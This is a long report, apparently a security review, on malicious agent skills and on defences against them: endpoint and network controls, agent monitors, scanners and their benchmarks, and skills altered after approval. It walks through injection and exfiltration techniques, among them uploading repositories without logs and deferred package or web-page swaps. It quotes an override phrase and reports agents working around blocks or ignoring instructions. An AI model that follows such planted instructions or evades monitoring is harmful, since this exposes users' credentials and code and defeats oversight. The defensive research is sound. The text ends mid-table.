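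Several of Elastic's detection rules fired. The evidence was consistent with a developer wanting remote access to a private dashboard, but also with something more serious, and Elastic did not decide which it was. It also did not attribute the activity to a skill. The EDR worked as intended, but analysts still lacked the context to judge the result.

Elastic's endpoint software blocked an apparent credential theft when an agent in Cursor tried to extract decrypted passwords and access tokens from a Mac's keychain. But Claude Code also reads its own login token from the keychain, as documented, so a rule against every keychain read would interfere with that agent's normal operation.

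### The older problem of trusted tools

Long before agents existed, attackers who broke into a computer were using the trusted programs that came with its operating system, a practice called living off the land. Windows, for example, includes several utilities that can download files. Administrators need these utilities, so instead of banning them, security teams write rules about suspicious uses, such as an unusual download or an unexpected program starting the utility.

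Agents now set off these rules during harmless work. In one of Sophos's examples, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the official Python installer with a Windows utility that attackers often misuse, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations, then switched to another utility, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after being blocked was once a sign of a live attacker, since a simple script would just fail. Sophos observes that harmless agents now do it routinely.

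A malicious skill also removes some of the clues defenders have relied on. An attacker who lives off the land, using tools already on the machine, first has to get in, which may leave signs of a break-in. With a skill, the user installs the attacker's instructions. The agent then works out suitable commands for each machine, so a rule that looks for one exact sequence of commands may miss some variants.

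But the attack must still have some effect, and defenders can look for it. Sysdig, a company that sells monitoring software, argues that many existing rules work unchanged on agents, including those for remote-control connections and attempts to gain higher privileges. Such rules could reasonably target the calculator skill that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. Sysdig also considers it hard to establish what is normal for an agent, which makes rules based on unusual activity less reliable.

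### Destinations and recognisable data

Network filtering would stop the theft of the .env file if the company blocked the attacker's server. Some filters block known malicious addresses, while stricter ones allow only approved destinations.

Blocking known malicious addresses can remain useful for months. Unit 42 found that a server from the early ClawHub attacks was still active more than three months after researchers had exposed it. An up-to-date blocklist would have stopped downloads from that server, but it might not have stopped the May 2026 skills for TradingView users, which used a new server.

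A filter that allows only approved destinations works even if nobody has reported the server, but it is difficult to use because developers and their agents use so many services. In Elastic's company-wide records, employees' agents used more than 300 different MCP servers, and 86% of those servers had only one or two users each. Some of the servers may run locally, so the figure isn't a count of websites, but it suggests that the use of a rare service is weak evidence of an attack.

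Unit 42 recommends comparing an agent's connections with the skill's documentation. If the deployment skill mentions only the hosting company, a connection to another server deserves attention. This works best if someone can link the connection to the skill. Canale and Soulis note that a filter elsewhere on the network can't identify which program opened a connection, and won't cover a laptop outside the company's network. Encryption also hides the content unless the company has a way to inspect encrypted traffic.

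Data-loss prevention looks for sensitive content, such as payment card numbers or text in the format of an API key. It could recognise the keys in the .env file and block the upload. But a legitimate skill also has to send a key to the hosting company to log in, so the rule must also consider the destination. Sending a key to an undocumented server is much better evidence of theft than sending a key or contacting such a server alone.

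Recognisable formats are less helpful for source code, which developers routinely upload to outside services such as GitHub. A filter that approves all of GitHub would allow an upload to an attacker's GitHub account, so the company would need a rule that checks who owns the receiving repository. Mitiga, a cloud security company, used this kind of upload in a demonstration.

### Mitiga's demonstration and the empty audit log

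Mitiga's *007* describes a skill that gives an agent useful advice on writing software tests. The skill's instructions also include copying the entire project to a repository controlled by the researchers, and define the testing job as incomplete until the agent has done so. The researchers ran the skill in Cursor.

Cursor did not follow the first version of the skill as the researchers had hoped. They then asked Cursor to help rewrite it to require less user involvement, and it did. In the successful run, the user had to interact with Cursor only four times. The agent wrote good tests and a tidy summary for the user, but it also uploaded the project to the researchers' public repository.

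Afterwards, the researchers opened a Cursor file called skill-audit.log and found it empty, even though the skill had run twice. They concluded that such an attack leaves "no prompts, no noise, no logs". Their own account doesn't fully support this, because four interactions gave the user some chance to notice a problem, and the upload created a visible pull request on GitHub (a proposal to add code to a repository) under the name Cursor Agent.

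Mitiga doesn't explain what Cursor normally records in that file. It also reports no results from EDR or network monitoring, either of which might have recorded the upload. The demonstration therefore shows that an investigator couldn't rely on this log, but not that every tool on the machine would have missed the attack.

Cursor can produce a much more complete record. Elastic used hooks to log shell commands, file reads and other tool calls, and collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines in about two months from May 2026. If Mitiga's test machine had used this system, the log should have included the commands that uploaded the project.

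In the deployment case, Elastic's log would show that the agent opened .env and would include the text of any upload command. It might also show that the agent opened the skill's SKILL.md shortly before, which would give an investigator a place to start. But Elastic chose not to record prompts, model responses or file contents, partly to protect employees' privacy. The investigator would therefore need a copy of the skill to find out whether the upload came from its instructions.

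A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks the log depends on, and on a Mac the log file's owner can edit it until Elastic's software collects it. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning sign when an active machine suddenly stops sending log entries.

Mitiga has since reported cases from outside its own laboratory. Its *PromptLogger* describes six sets of instruction files from public repositories that collect prompts, access tokens and other material from coding agents and send it to an attacker. According to Mitiga, the files do this without malware and often leave an empty audit log. These cases make the demonstration more relevant to real users, but an empty agent log is little evidence of what EDR or a network filter would have recorded.

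### Whether text is a blind spot

Kropotov, Yarochkin and Gelfand argue in *AI Skills as an Emerging Attack Surface in Critical Sectors* that traditional security tools are "simply not prepared to detect malicious content in unstructured text data" because the tools look for known signatures and patterns. The three work for TrendAI, a business unit of the security company Trend Micro. TrendAI recommends security software that can interpret the meaning of a skill.

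The claim that plain-language instructions escape security controls is largely right about detecting a malicious skill from its text. For example, antivirus engines found nothing wrong with the Yahoo Finance skill, even though its instructions led to malware. An instruction to upload a file also has no fixed wording for a signature to match.

Traditional tools can still detect and respond to the attack's effects without interpreting the text that caused them. Sophos blocked access to browser credentials regardless of which instructions had led the agent there, and antivirus engines recognised the infostealer at the end of the Yahoo Finance attack. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that created scheduled jobs to keep a connection to the attacker open. Endpoint software has long monitored scheduled jobs because conventional malware uses them too.

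TrendAI's own advice relies heavily on conventional methods. Kropotov and colleagues recommend checking skill files for unexpected changes, watching for unusual access to credentials, reviewing firewall and domain-name records, and using data-loss prevention. They tested none of these measures against malicious skills, so the report supports its claim with argument rather than detection results.

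File monitoring can protect a skill that a company has already checked. If someone edits the file outside the usual approval process, the monitoring software can raise an alarm without analyzing what the new text means. Monitoring doesn't help with a skill that was malicious when the company installed it, because the file hasn't changed.

Some attacks give endpoint controls very little to detect. When an agent follows the skill that falsifies malaria figures for Nigeria, it can make its usual request to the World Health Organization and then give the user a false answer. A person who checks the original figures could find the error, but nothing the agent did would trigger an EDR rule about processes and files.

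The skill that sends hidden copies of sales emails is easier to detect because data-loss prevention could flag the spreadsheet sent with them, even though the agent uses an approved email service.

### Products that monitor the agent itself

Security companies have begun to add information from the agent to what their endpoint tools already collect. Microsoft's endpoint security product, Defender, does this through hooks that some agents provide. The hooks let Defender inspect information as it reaches the agent and stop a tool call before it runs.

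Microsoft gives an example close to the deployment case. A coding agent opens a web page with hidden instructions to read the local .env file and send it to an outside address. Defender identifies the injection and blocks the agent's next action. Administrators can instead have Defender record such detections without blocking them.

That example involves an indirect injection. A malicious deployment skill is harder to catch because the agent is supposed to follow its instructions. Microsoft says Defender can catch injections in files as well as web pages, but its description includes no detection rate for malicious lines mixed in with a skill's legitimate ones.

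Defender's coverage is also limited. It can discover more than 20 kinds of local agent, but its real-time blocking began with only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Miller (2026) called this range "narrow but important" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an independent analyst's report published in June, when the features were still in preview. A company can learn from an inventory that someone uses another agent, but the inventory won't stop that agent from sending out a file.

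Microsoft is making similar changes to data-loss prevention. Its Purview product can inspect the values in an agent's tool call and block sensitive data before it leaves. In the deployment case, this could catch the keys in an upload request. If a script did the upload, the tool call might contain only the command to start the script, so the company would still need ordinary endpoint or network monitoring.

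Several new products are sold mainly on their ability to connect these two kinds of evidence. CrowdStrike (2026), another endpoint security company, announced Falcon Guardian on 1 September, arguing that older tools were not designed to connect an agent's activity with the system actions that follow. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* describes a product that groups shell commands and file access by agent session and lists the skills in use. An analyst could then see that the file access occurred while the deployment skill was available, instead of seeing an isolated event under the developer's name.

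The most detailed public results come from Uber, which has used the system described in *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) on more than 7,200 machines. The system reads the session histories that agents save locally and links each action to the user's request and the model's recorded reasoning. If a user asks for a summary of a work ticket but the agent reads SSH keys and contacts an outside server, ADR can flag the mismatch. One language model screens the sessions, and a second, which has access to tool source code and company policies, investigates the suspicious ones.

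The researchers tested ADR on 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. It detected 28 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Three other agent security tools detected between 8 and 17 attacks, and each wrongly flagged at least 30 harmless tasks. ADR detected only one of five attacks that abused permissions. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and it covers agents that use MCP tools but does not include malicious skills.

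ADR's results were messier in production than on the benchmark. Of the sessions ADR sent to Uber's analysts, 49% were false positives. Another 17% involved real attack techniques but no malice, mostly because Uber's own security teams were running tests. Complex sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase, caused many of the false positives.

Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request could help in the deployment case, since publishing a website doesn't normally require sending every key to a second server. But a legitimate skill can include steps the user never mentioned, such as notifying another service, so the monitoring system would also need the company's rules on what is allowed.

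ADR collects its records once an hour, and Uber found that exposed credentials had often left the company before analysts saw an alert. Uber added a hook that searches prompts for likely credentials and can block them before they reach the agent. Of 212 likely credentials the hook flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. Precision doesn't measure how many credentials the hook missed.

### Missing independent tests

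CrowdStrike claims to detect 99% of prompt attacks, according to Forkast. The article doesn't describe the test behind this number, and not every prompt attack involves a malicious skill. A high detection rate is also of limited use without the false alarm rate, because a legitimate skill can trigger the same rules.

Independent laboratories test conventional EDR, but none appears to have published a comparable test for skills. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), for example, reports on a March test of a Bitdefender product against a 14-stage attack. A comparable test for skills would run benign and malicious versions in the same agent, including some that read the same files and use the same services, and would count both missed attacks and false alarms. Sophos's figures can't substitute for such a test, because they describe alerts from agents that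 were mostly doing harmless work and include no known set of malicious skills to measure against.

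## What can be learned by inspecting a skill before installation

Endpoint tools respond once an agent is running. A company or registry can also examine a skill folder before anyone uses it. Either can check the scripts with static code analysis, an established way of examining a program without running it.

Suppose a skill for publishing websites includes a Python script. The analyser parses the script into assignments, conditions, loops and function calls, then traces how data moves between them. It looks for paths from a source, where sensitive data enters the program, to a sink, where data could do harm. If the script opens the .env file containing the developer's passwords, and the file's contents can reach a request to an outside server, the analyser reports the path. It can also flag dangerous calls, such as one that downloads a program and runs it.

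Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, built this kind of tracing into a scanner for skills. It makes five checks: for suspicious patterns, for statistical signs of encoded content, for source-to-sink paths, for unusual combinations of software libraries, and for differences between what SKILL.md declares and what the code does. The scanner combines the results into a score from 0 to 100:

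$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \hat{s}_i + \text{bonus}$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the result of check $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Source-to-sink paths have the largest weight, 0.30, because complete paths are rare in harmless code. The bonus applies when several independent checks find something. A score of 25 or more counts as a detection.

The researchers tested the scanner on 266 malicious skills, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real ones. It detected 93% of the skills that stole data but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files. A script that deletes someone's projects can use the same function as one that clears out temporary files, and it doesn't need to send anything to a server. The scanner detected only five of 12 prompt injections, and those five contained blocks of code. The rates are rough because some of these samples are small, but one would expect this pattern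 from a method designed for programs.

### Where code analysis stops

The body of SKILL.md has no fixed grammar. An analyser can recognise a file name or a command in it, but an instruction such as "keep a copy of the settings in the usual place" names neither a file nor a destination. The model infers both later from the user's request and the rest of its context window.

The body also has no fixed control flow (the order in which a program's steps run). Python evaluates a condition by exact rules, but if a skill calls for extra steps "when the deployment looks unreliable", whether they run depends on how the model interprets "unreliable".

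Data flow is just as hard to trace. One step might tell the agent to read the project's settings, which may contain passwords, and a later step might tell it to send a full status report to an outside service. The passwords could pass between the steps through the context window. No variable connects the two steps, so the analyser can't establish whether the model will include the passwords in the report.

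Some problems are visible only to someone who reads a skill's text and code together. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of skills that leak credentials, in which detecting 76.3% of cases required reading both.

### Input validation and dependency scanning

Input validation checks that a value has the expected form before a program uses it. For example, a flight-search program can reject an airport code that doesn't have three letters. Skill scripts need such checks too. Mecca and colleagues found a public skill that inserted part of a request directly into a shell command, so an attacker's text could run as a command. None of the six models they tested carried out the attack. Handling the value properly would remove the vulnerability.

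No comparable rule exists for the body of SKILL.md. An instruction such as "Upload the finished report to this address" is well-formed no matter who owns the address.

Dependency scanning lists the outside packages a program uses and checks them against records of known flaws and malicious releases. It works for a script that declares its packages in the standard way. But a skill can also introduce a dependency in an ordinary sentence, with a link to a download that appears in no package registry. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them used a fake prerequisite of this kind. A scanner can flag such links, but the linked program isn't in the skill's folder, and its owner can replace it after the scan.

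Guo and colleagues also tested five scanners for software packages and six defences against prompt injection, each built for only one half of the problem. Some detected many malicious skills only because they flagged almost everything. The worst tool flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

### Rules, language models and hybrids

Skill scanners are designed to inspect the whole folder. Some use fixed rules, such as lists of suspicious phrases and code patterns. Others ask a language model to judge the skill, and hybrids do both. Rules take little compute and give the same result each time. Chen and colleagues' rule-based system processed 142 skills a second, and they estimate that a language model would process about one. However, a language model can compare an instruction with the skill's apparent purpose.

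Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The table shows six of the configurations.

| Scanner | Main method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
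| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules and a language model | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus signatures | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that found the most malicious skills also flagged many harmless ones. Legitimate skills also install helpers, run shell commands and require access tokens, so a model that treats these as warning signs will often be wrong.

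Two of the stronger scanners missed most skills that put false or biased content into an agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard detected 35.8% and Cisco's scanner, when used with a language model, detected 32.1%. Such a skill may contain only instructions about what to write, as may a legitimate skill for writing reports.

Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always improve it. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a small model, Qwen3 8B, to Cisco's scanner, it detected 68 of 80 malicious skills, down from 73, and flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones, up from 33. With the much more capable Claude Sonnet 5, the same scanner flagged all 165 altered skills that Mecca and colleagues took from *SKILL-INJECT*. Without a model, it flagged one, which contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions".

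Hybrids can save money by sending a skill to the model only if the rules find something suspicious. Chen and colleagues recommend this, but it would let through attacks that their rules miss. The file-destroying skills they tested triggered none of the five checks, so the model would not have reviewed them.

### How SkillSecurer works

Mecca and colleagues' SkillSecurer uses a language model to review every skill. The model receives a snapshot of the complete folder, including instructions, metadata, scripts and configuration files, and doesn't run any of the code. It can detect that a skill links to an outside page but can't determine what the page will contain later.

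In the first stage, the model looks for anything that could plausibly lead an agent to exceed the skill's stated function, its declared capabilities or the user's authorisation. Each finding has a category, a severity, an explanation and a quotation from the skill. Ordinary software checks that the quotation appears in the skill's folder and discards the finding if it doesn't. This removes findings that quote invented text, but the model can still misjudge real text.

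If any findings remain, the model makes a second pass and proposes a patched version of the skill. It is instructed to remove or neutralise each risk with as few changes as possible.

A SkillSecurer finding is a claim about risk, not an accusation against the skill's author, so SkillSecurer is closer to studies that counted vulnerable skills than to those that counted malicious ones.

The researchers tested it on 345 skills with known injections. They took 165 from *SKILL-INJECT* and generated the other 180 with a separate component, which rewrote 20 harmless skills to contain each of nine kinds of attack. For every case they kept a record of the inserted text, so they could check whether the scanner had found the attack or had merely complained about something else in the file. Their verification software compared the inserted text $\delta$ with the quotation $q_i$ in each finding:

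$$r = \max_i \ \text{sim}(\delta, q_i)$$

The similarity score ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (exact match). A score of at least 0.8 counted as a correct identification, and a separate language model judged the remaining cases.

With Claude Sonnet 5, SkillSecurer identified all 345 injections. The same model gave these results in other scanners:

| Scanner | Identified in the 180 generated cases | Identified in the 165 *SKILL-INJECT* cases |
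|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | 100% | 100% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 93.9% | 78.8–79.4% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 53.9–93.9% | 47.3–85.5% |

The figures are ranges because some reports were too vague to match to a particular injection. Cisco's scanner raised an alarm on every *SKILL-INJECT* case but identified the actual injection in only about four out of five.

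The perfect score needs qualification. Mecca and colleagues chose Sonnet 5 because it had performed best on the same 165 *SKILL-INJECT* cases, and they built the other 180 from skills SkillSecurer had already found clean. SkillSecurer's lead over SkillSpector was only three cases, which is weak evidence for their view that broad reasoning beats a set of specialised checks. The gap was wider with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. With it, SkillSecurer identified 91.7% of the generated injections and SkillSpector 75.0%.

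The choice of model also affected the cost of the scan and whether it worked. Scanning the 165 skills with Sonnet 5 cost about nine cents per skill. The researchers had to exclude Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model, because its cybersecurity safeguards stopped every run.

### What SkillSecurer found in ordinary skills

SkillSecurer's behaviour on harmless skills matters as much as its alarms on all 345 cases, because a scanner that flagged every skill would have raised those alarms too. Mecca and colleagues ran SkillSecurer on 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal. It flagged 45 of them (34.6%) and produced 87 separate findings. Three reviewers examined each finding, and a majority agreed with 74. The reviewers considered none of the skills malicious.

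The false-alarm rate depends on what the user wants to know. Reviewers rejected only 14.9% of the findings, which is a good result for a tool that looks for weaknesses. Someone who only wanted to avoid malicious skills would have received 45 warnings, none of them useful. Mecca and colleagues compare their 14.9% with false-positive rates of 42.4% to 84.0% for other scanners on likely-benign skills. Those rates appear to be shares of skills, not findings, so 34.6% would be a fairer comparison.

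The researchers then used SkillSecurer to scan 954 popular skills from skills.sh, and it flagged 168 (17.6%). Reviewers checked a sample of 100 findings and confirmed 84. Many of the rejected findings were valid only if an attacker could control some input or later step, and nothing in the skill indicated that one could.

Skills.sh publishes audits from three other scanners, and at least one of them had flagged 378 of the same skills. Only 104 skills appeared on both lists. Much of the disagreement came from Snyk, which flagged 263 skills for reading third-party content. Reading such content can expose an agent to indirect injection, but a skill for summarising web pages can hardly avoid doing so.

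### Repairing a skill

SkillSecurer produced a complete patch for 75 of the 84 confirmed findings, and reviewers judged 65 of those patches effective. Most of the missing patches were for two exceptionally long skills.

The researchers also attacked five of the flagged skills in isolated containers, using six models. They left the skills unchanged and put the harmful content in material the skills were meant to process, such as support tickets and web pages. The attacks succeeded in 13 of 30 runs before patching and in three afterwards.

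All three remaining failures involved patches written as instructions. One patch required the agent to show the user a warning and wait for agreement, but the model skipped that step. Another put a prohibition in the troubleshooting section, and two models did what it prohibited without first consulting that section. A patch written as instructions works only if the model reads and follows them, so changing the command or script itself is more dependable.

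Patching is mainly useful for skills whose authors meant no harm but left weaknesses. If a scan shows that an author intended harm, removing the skill is more sensible, since the author may have hidden something else in it.

### Adding evidence from a test run

Truong-Le and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: the skill's contents, matches from a large rule set, and a record of an agent trying the skill in an isolated environment. A group of language models then reached a verdict. The researchers tested each combination on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

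| Evidence available to the models | Malicious skills detected, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and test run | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The test run made the largest difference, but it goes beyond inspection. Without the test run, rule matches made the models far less likely to label a skill malicious, which eliminated most false alarms but also half of the detections.

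Even the full system could produce contradictory findings. It labelled a harmless skill called research-lookup as malware, with a score of 92 out of 100. The skill's setup steps download an installer from a software company, and its script uses an API key to log in to a service. The system's report described the setup steps as benign in one finding and treated them as an attack in another.

### Whether the test sets resemble real skills

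A single scanner's results can vary widely between test sets. Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, detected 91% of the malicious skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, 35.6% in Guo and colleagues', and 2.5% in *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Some of the difference comes from the rules of each test. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, while Wang, Liu and colleagues counted only serious alerts and gave the scanner only the main instruction text.

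The skills also differ. Guo and colleagues generated most of their malicious skills to cover many kinds of attack, and confirmed each one by running it. Their 703 skills from public sources are more realistic but much less varied. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.6% delivered conventional malware. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of these public skills but only 21.6% of the whole collection. It detected none of 91 malicious skills in another benchmark, *AgentTrap* (2026).

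Neither generated malicious skills nor known real ones are a fair sample of future attacks. Tests on generated skills can measure detection of attacks that nobody uses, while tests on known real ones mostly measure detection of a few past campaigns.

Scanners can also learn features specific to the collections they were trained on. Wang and colleagues merged skills from several public datasets and trained simple text classifiers on them. The best classifier flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources, but 62.4% of harmless skills from sources it hadn't seen. It still caught almost all the malicious skills from those new sources, so it had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as dangerous.

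Most test sets also contain a far higher proportion of malicious skills than a registry does. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner that traces inputs into sensitive operations and looks for risks that arise only when skills interact. On 5,520 test skills, it detected 95.05% of the unsafe ones (its recall) and wrongly flagged 7.06% of the safe ones. Of its alarms, 96.95% were correct (its precision), partly because about 70% of the test skills were unsafe.

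Truong-Le and colleagues' full system detected 85% of malicious skills and flagged 8.3% of harmless ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in two registries. If those were the only malicious ones and the system performed equally well there, it would find about 133 of them and wrongly flag about 8,200 other skills. Reviewers would have to clear roughly 60 harmless skills for each malicious one they found. The true number of malicious skills is probably higher, but unless it were many times higher, most flagged skills would still be harmless.

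### What a scanner would need to know

Guo and colleagues say many of these errors occur because text patterns alone can't establish whether an instruction is malicious. That usually depends on whether the skill's advertised task justifies the instruction, so a scanner has to compare the instructions with some account of what the skill should do.

The description field is a poor basis for this comparison. For example, the description "Edits PowerPoint reports" would neither permit nor rule out the backup instruction in the presentation skill discussed earlier.

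A more exact statement could allow the skill to change the presentation the user names and save it in the same folder, but prohibit it from contacting outside servers. The backup instruction would then break a stated rule, no matter who owned the address. A company that wanted backups could add its own approved destination.

However, someone would have to write such statements, and a malicious author could declare the upload. A company that wrote its own rules would have to write them for every skill. Existing declarations help little. Chen and colleagues gave mismatches between declared and actual behaviour the lowest weight in their score because even harmless skills declare their capabilities inconsistently.

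Current benchmarks partly hide this difficulty. Of the 165 *SKILL-INJECT* cases used to test SkillSecurer, 92 were contextual injections, which can be legitimate in the right setting, but the test counted them all as attacks. A scanner that flagged every backup instruction would do well on these cases but would also flag legitimate backups to a company's own server.

### Disguised skills and crude ones

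Attackers can also adapt to scanners. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reported in July 2026 that disguised malicious skills passed most of the scanners researchers tested. Liu, Hu and colleagues found in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (May 2026) that malicious skills with no explicit code drew few or no detections.

Defenders reply that many attackers don't take this trouble. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a registry could stop a very large class of current malicious skills by holding back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. Their critical detectors caught nearly all the confirmed malicious skills, but that result is somewhat circular, because they looked for malicious skills only among those flagged by at least one of their detectors and so could not count any that every detector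 missed.

Guo and colleagues' results support the argument better. VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the publicly collected skills that delivered malware and raised only four false alarms on 4,000 harmless skills. A registry could automatically block the skills it flags, with almost no effect on honest authors. This would have stopped most of that collection, including hundreds of near-copies from the same two accounts.

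Having people review every critical finding would take more work. Guo and colleagues cite more than 500 new skills a day on the major platforms. If 13.4% of them had a critical finding, as in the Snyk study, reviewers would have to examine at least 67 skills a day.

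## How a skill can change after it has been approved

A reviewer approves a skill's files as they are on the day of the review. The agent may run the skill weeks later, and by then the skill's author may have changed the files or something they rely on. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Registry review, a user's one-time approval and a digital signature all leave this gap open. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular set of files. An author can sign a harmless version in June and a harmful one in July, and both signatures will be valid. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the phrase "checked once, trusted forever" for cases like skill packaging, where software checks a signature at installation and relies on that check every time the skill is used.

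A stricter method is to compare the skill's current files with the approved ones. Software can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which changes if even one character changes. If $F_0$ is the set of files the user approved, $F_t$ is the set at a later time $t$, and $h$ is the hash function, the check passes when

$$h(F_t) = h(F_0)$$

If the hash check passes, the files are, for practical purposes, unchanged. But the agent's behaviour can also depend on $P_t$, the outside packages that the skill's scripts install, and $W_t$, the web pages it consults. Neither is in the equation, so either can change without affecting the hash.

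| What changes | Does a hash of the skill's files reveal it? | What would keep the approved version in use |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | Yes, if the hash covers the whole folder | Pinning the skill to that version |
| A package that a script installs | No | Pinning the package's version and hash |
| A web page the skill consults | No | Keeping a copy of the page in the skill folder |

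### Altered files: the Zenity campaign

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real campaign that changed skills after people had begun installing them. On 2 July 2026, an attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name almost identical to that of the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole project, including its skills. The first installs appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. The skill files were still exact copies of the legitimate ones, so the publisher was the only thing a reviewer could have objected to.

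On 11 July the attacker added harmful instructions and put copies of a new setup guide in seven places in the repository. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, but they directed the agent to the guide if Paperclip was unavailable. The guide instructed the agent to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The skills kept their names and install counts, and that day they reached number eight on the registry's trending list.

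A hash of each complete skill folder would have revealed the new guide, but not the code the attacker added outside those folders on 6 July. That code, in the copied Paperclip program, also downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server.

Someone who installed a skill on 7 July had a harmless copy, which stayed harmless until they updated it. The change endangered people who updated and new users who trusted the skill because the clean version had been popular. Zenity Labs gives no figure for either group.

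By 2 August, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. Zenity Labs warns that these are not unique users, partly because many of the skills refer to one another and shared a repository. On 11 July, the site showed about 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six together, almost exactly six times as many. The simplest explanation is that most installations added all six skills, in which case 1.7 million installs would correspond to roughly 300,000 installations of the full set.

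Even that would not be the number of victims, because some installations date from before 11 July, and an agent had to follow the setup guide or run the altered Paperclip program before anything was stolen. Li and colleagues overlook this when they attribute all 1.7 million installations to a single malicious skill.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the altered skills remained available for three weeks. Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August while preparing to run a large batch of skills in isolation. The packages may have been easier to recognise because they contained the credential-stealing code itself, rather than a written instruction to download it. One campaign is too little evidence to judge which registry is safer.

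### A replaced package: the SafeDep demonstration

*Agent Skills Threat Model*, by the software security company SafeDep, describes a deferred dependency attack, in which a skill's script relies on a package the attacker controls, with the version deliberately left open. Li and colleagues explain how SafeDep researchers demonstrated such an attack in January 2026.

A Python script can list the packages it needs in a comment at the top. The tool uv reads the list, installs any missing packages and runs the script. If the list names a package without a version, uv installs the current version without notifying the user.

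An attacker publishes a skill containing a harmless script that depends on a harmless package, or on one that doesn't exist yet. After the skill passes review, the attacker publishes a malicious version of the package, and uv installs it the next time the agent runs the script. The skill folder hasn't changed, so its hash is the same as it was at review.

At review time, a scanner cannot find the malicious code because it does not exist yet, which is why Li and colleagues call the attack undetectable at that stage. The scanner can flag the missing version number, but this omission is so common that the warning would also apply to many harmless skills.

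The remedy is to pin each package, which means naming its exact version and preferably its hash. Packages often depend on other packages, so developers use a lockfile, a generated list of everything a program installs. Li and colleagues estimate that this would take authors almost no effort. An honest author would still have to update the list to receive security fixes. In SafeDep's scenario, the attacker is the author and has no reason to pin anything, so pinning would stop the attack only if the registry or the harness rejected scripts with unpinned packages.

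An honest author can also make a skill vulnerable by accident. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names when they write code, and an attacker who notices such a name can register it. According to Li and colleagues, Aikido Security found skills whose instructions ran packages with invented names that attackers later registered.

### A rewritten web page: the AIR Security test

AIR Security, which also investigated the TrojanPony campaign, published an experiment in June 2026 in which the skill itself never contained the harmful instructions. The Hacker News (2026) describes the skill, brand-landingpage, as a tool for designing a web page with Google's Stitch. AIR Security submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The skill was accepted within a few days, so it could display the collection's stars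 as its own. AIR Security then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill instructed the agent to read the Stitch documentation, treat it as the "ground truth", install the required software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. All of this is reasonable for a new product whose setup changes often. But the link went to a domain that AIR Security controlled. At first, it led to Google's documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, the company substituted a page that had agents download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address back to AIR Security.

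Li and colleagues point out that a hash of the skill's files would have stayed the same throughout. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises users to check every outside address against a skill's stated purpose, but a user who opened this link before the switch would have found the right documentation, with the unfamiliar domain as the only possible warning sign.

AIR Security reported that every scanner it tried passed the skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 2 May that is still public, rates the skill safe. It notes that the agent will install outside software and warns of indirect prompt injection, but it attributes that risk to the user's answers to the design interview and doesn't mention the documentation page.

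At least one other scanner flagged very similar text. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) records a "suspicious" verdict from 19 April on another Stitch skill, because it could install software and request a secret key that its listing didn't declare. Implexa's *brand frontend*, an aggregator's copy of that skill, contains passages identical to those in AIR Security's skill, though nothing establishes that AIR Security published both. The scanner still rated the instructions as consistent with the skill's purpose, so its warning didn't identify the attack.

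Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the company's account against the traces it had left on GitHub. His work and the registry's listing (skills.sh, *brand-landingpage*, 2026) support some of its claims but not others.

| AIR Security's claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
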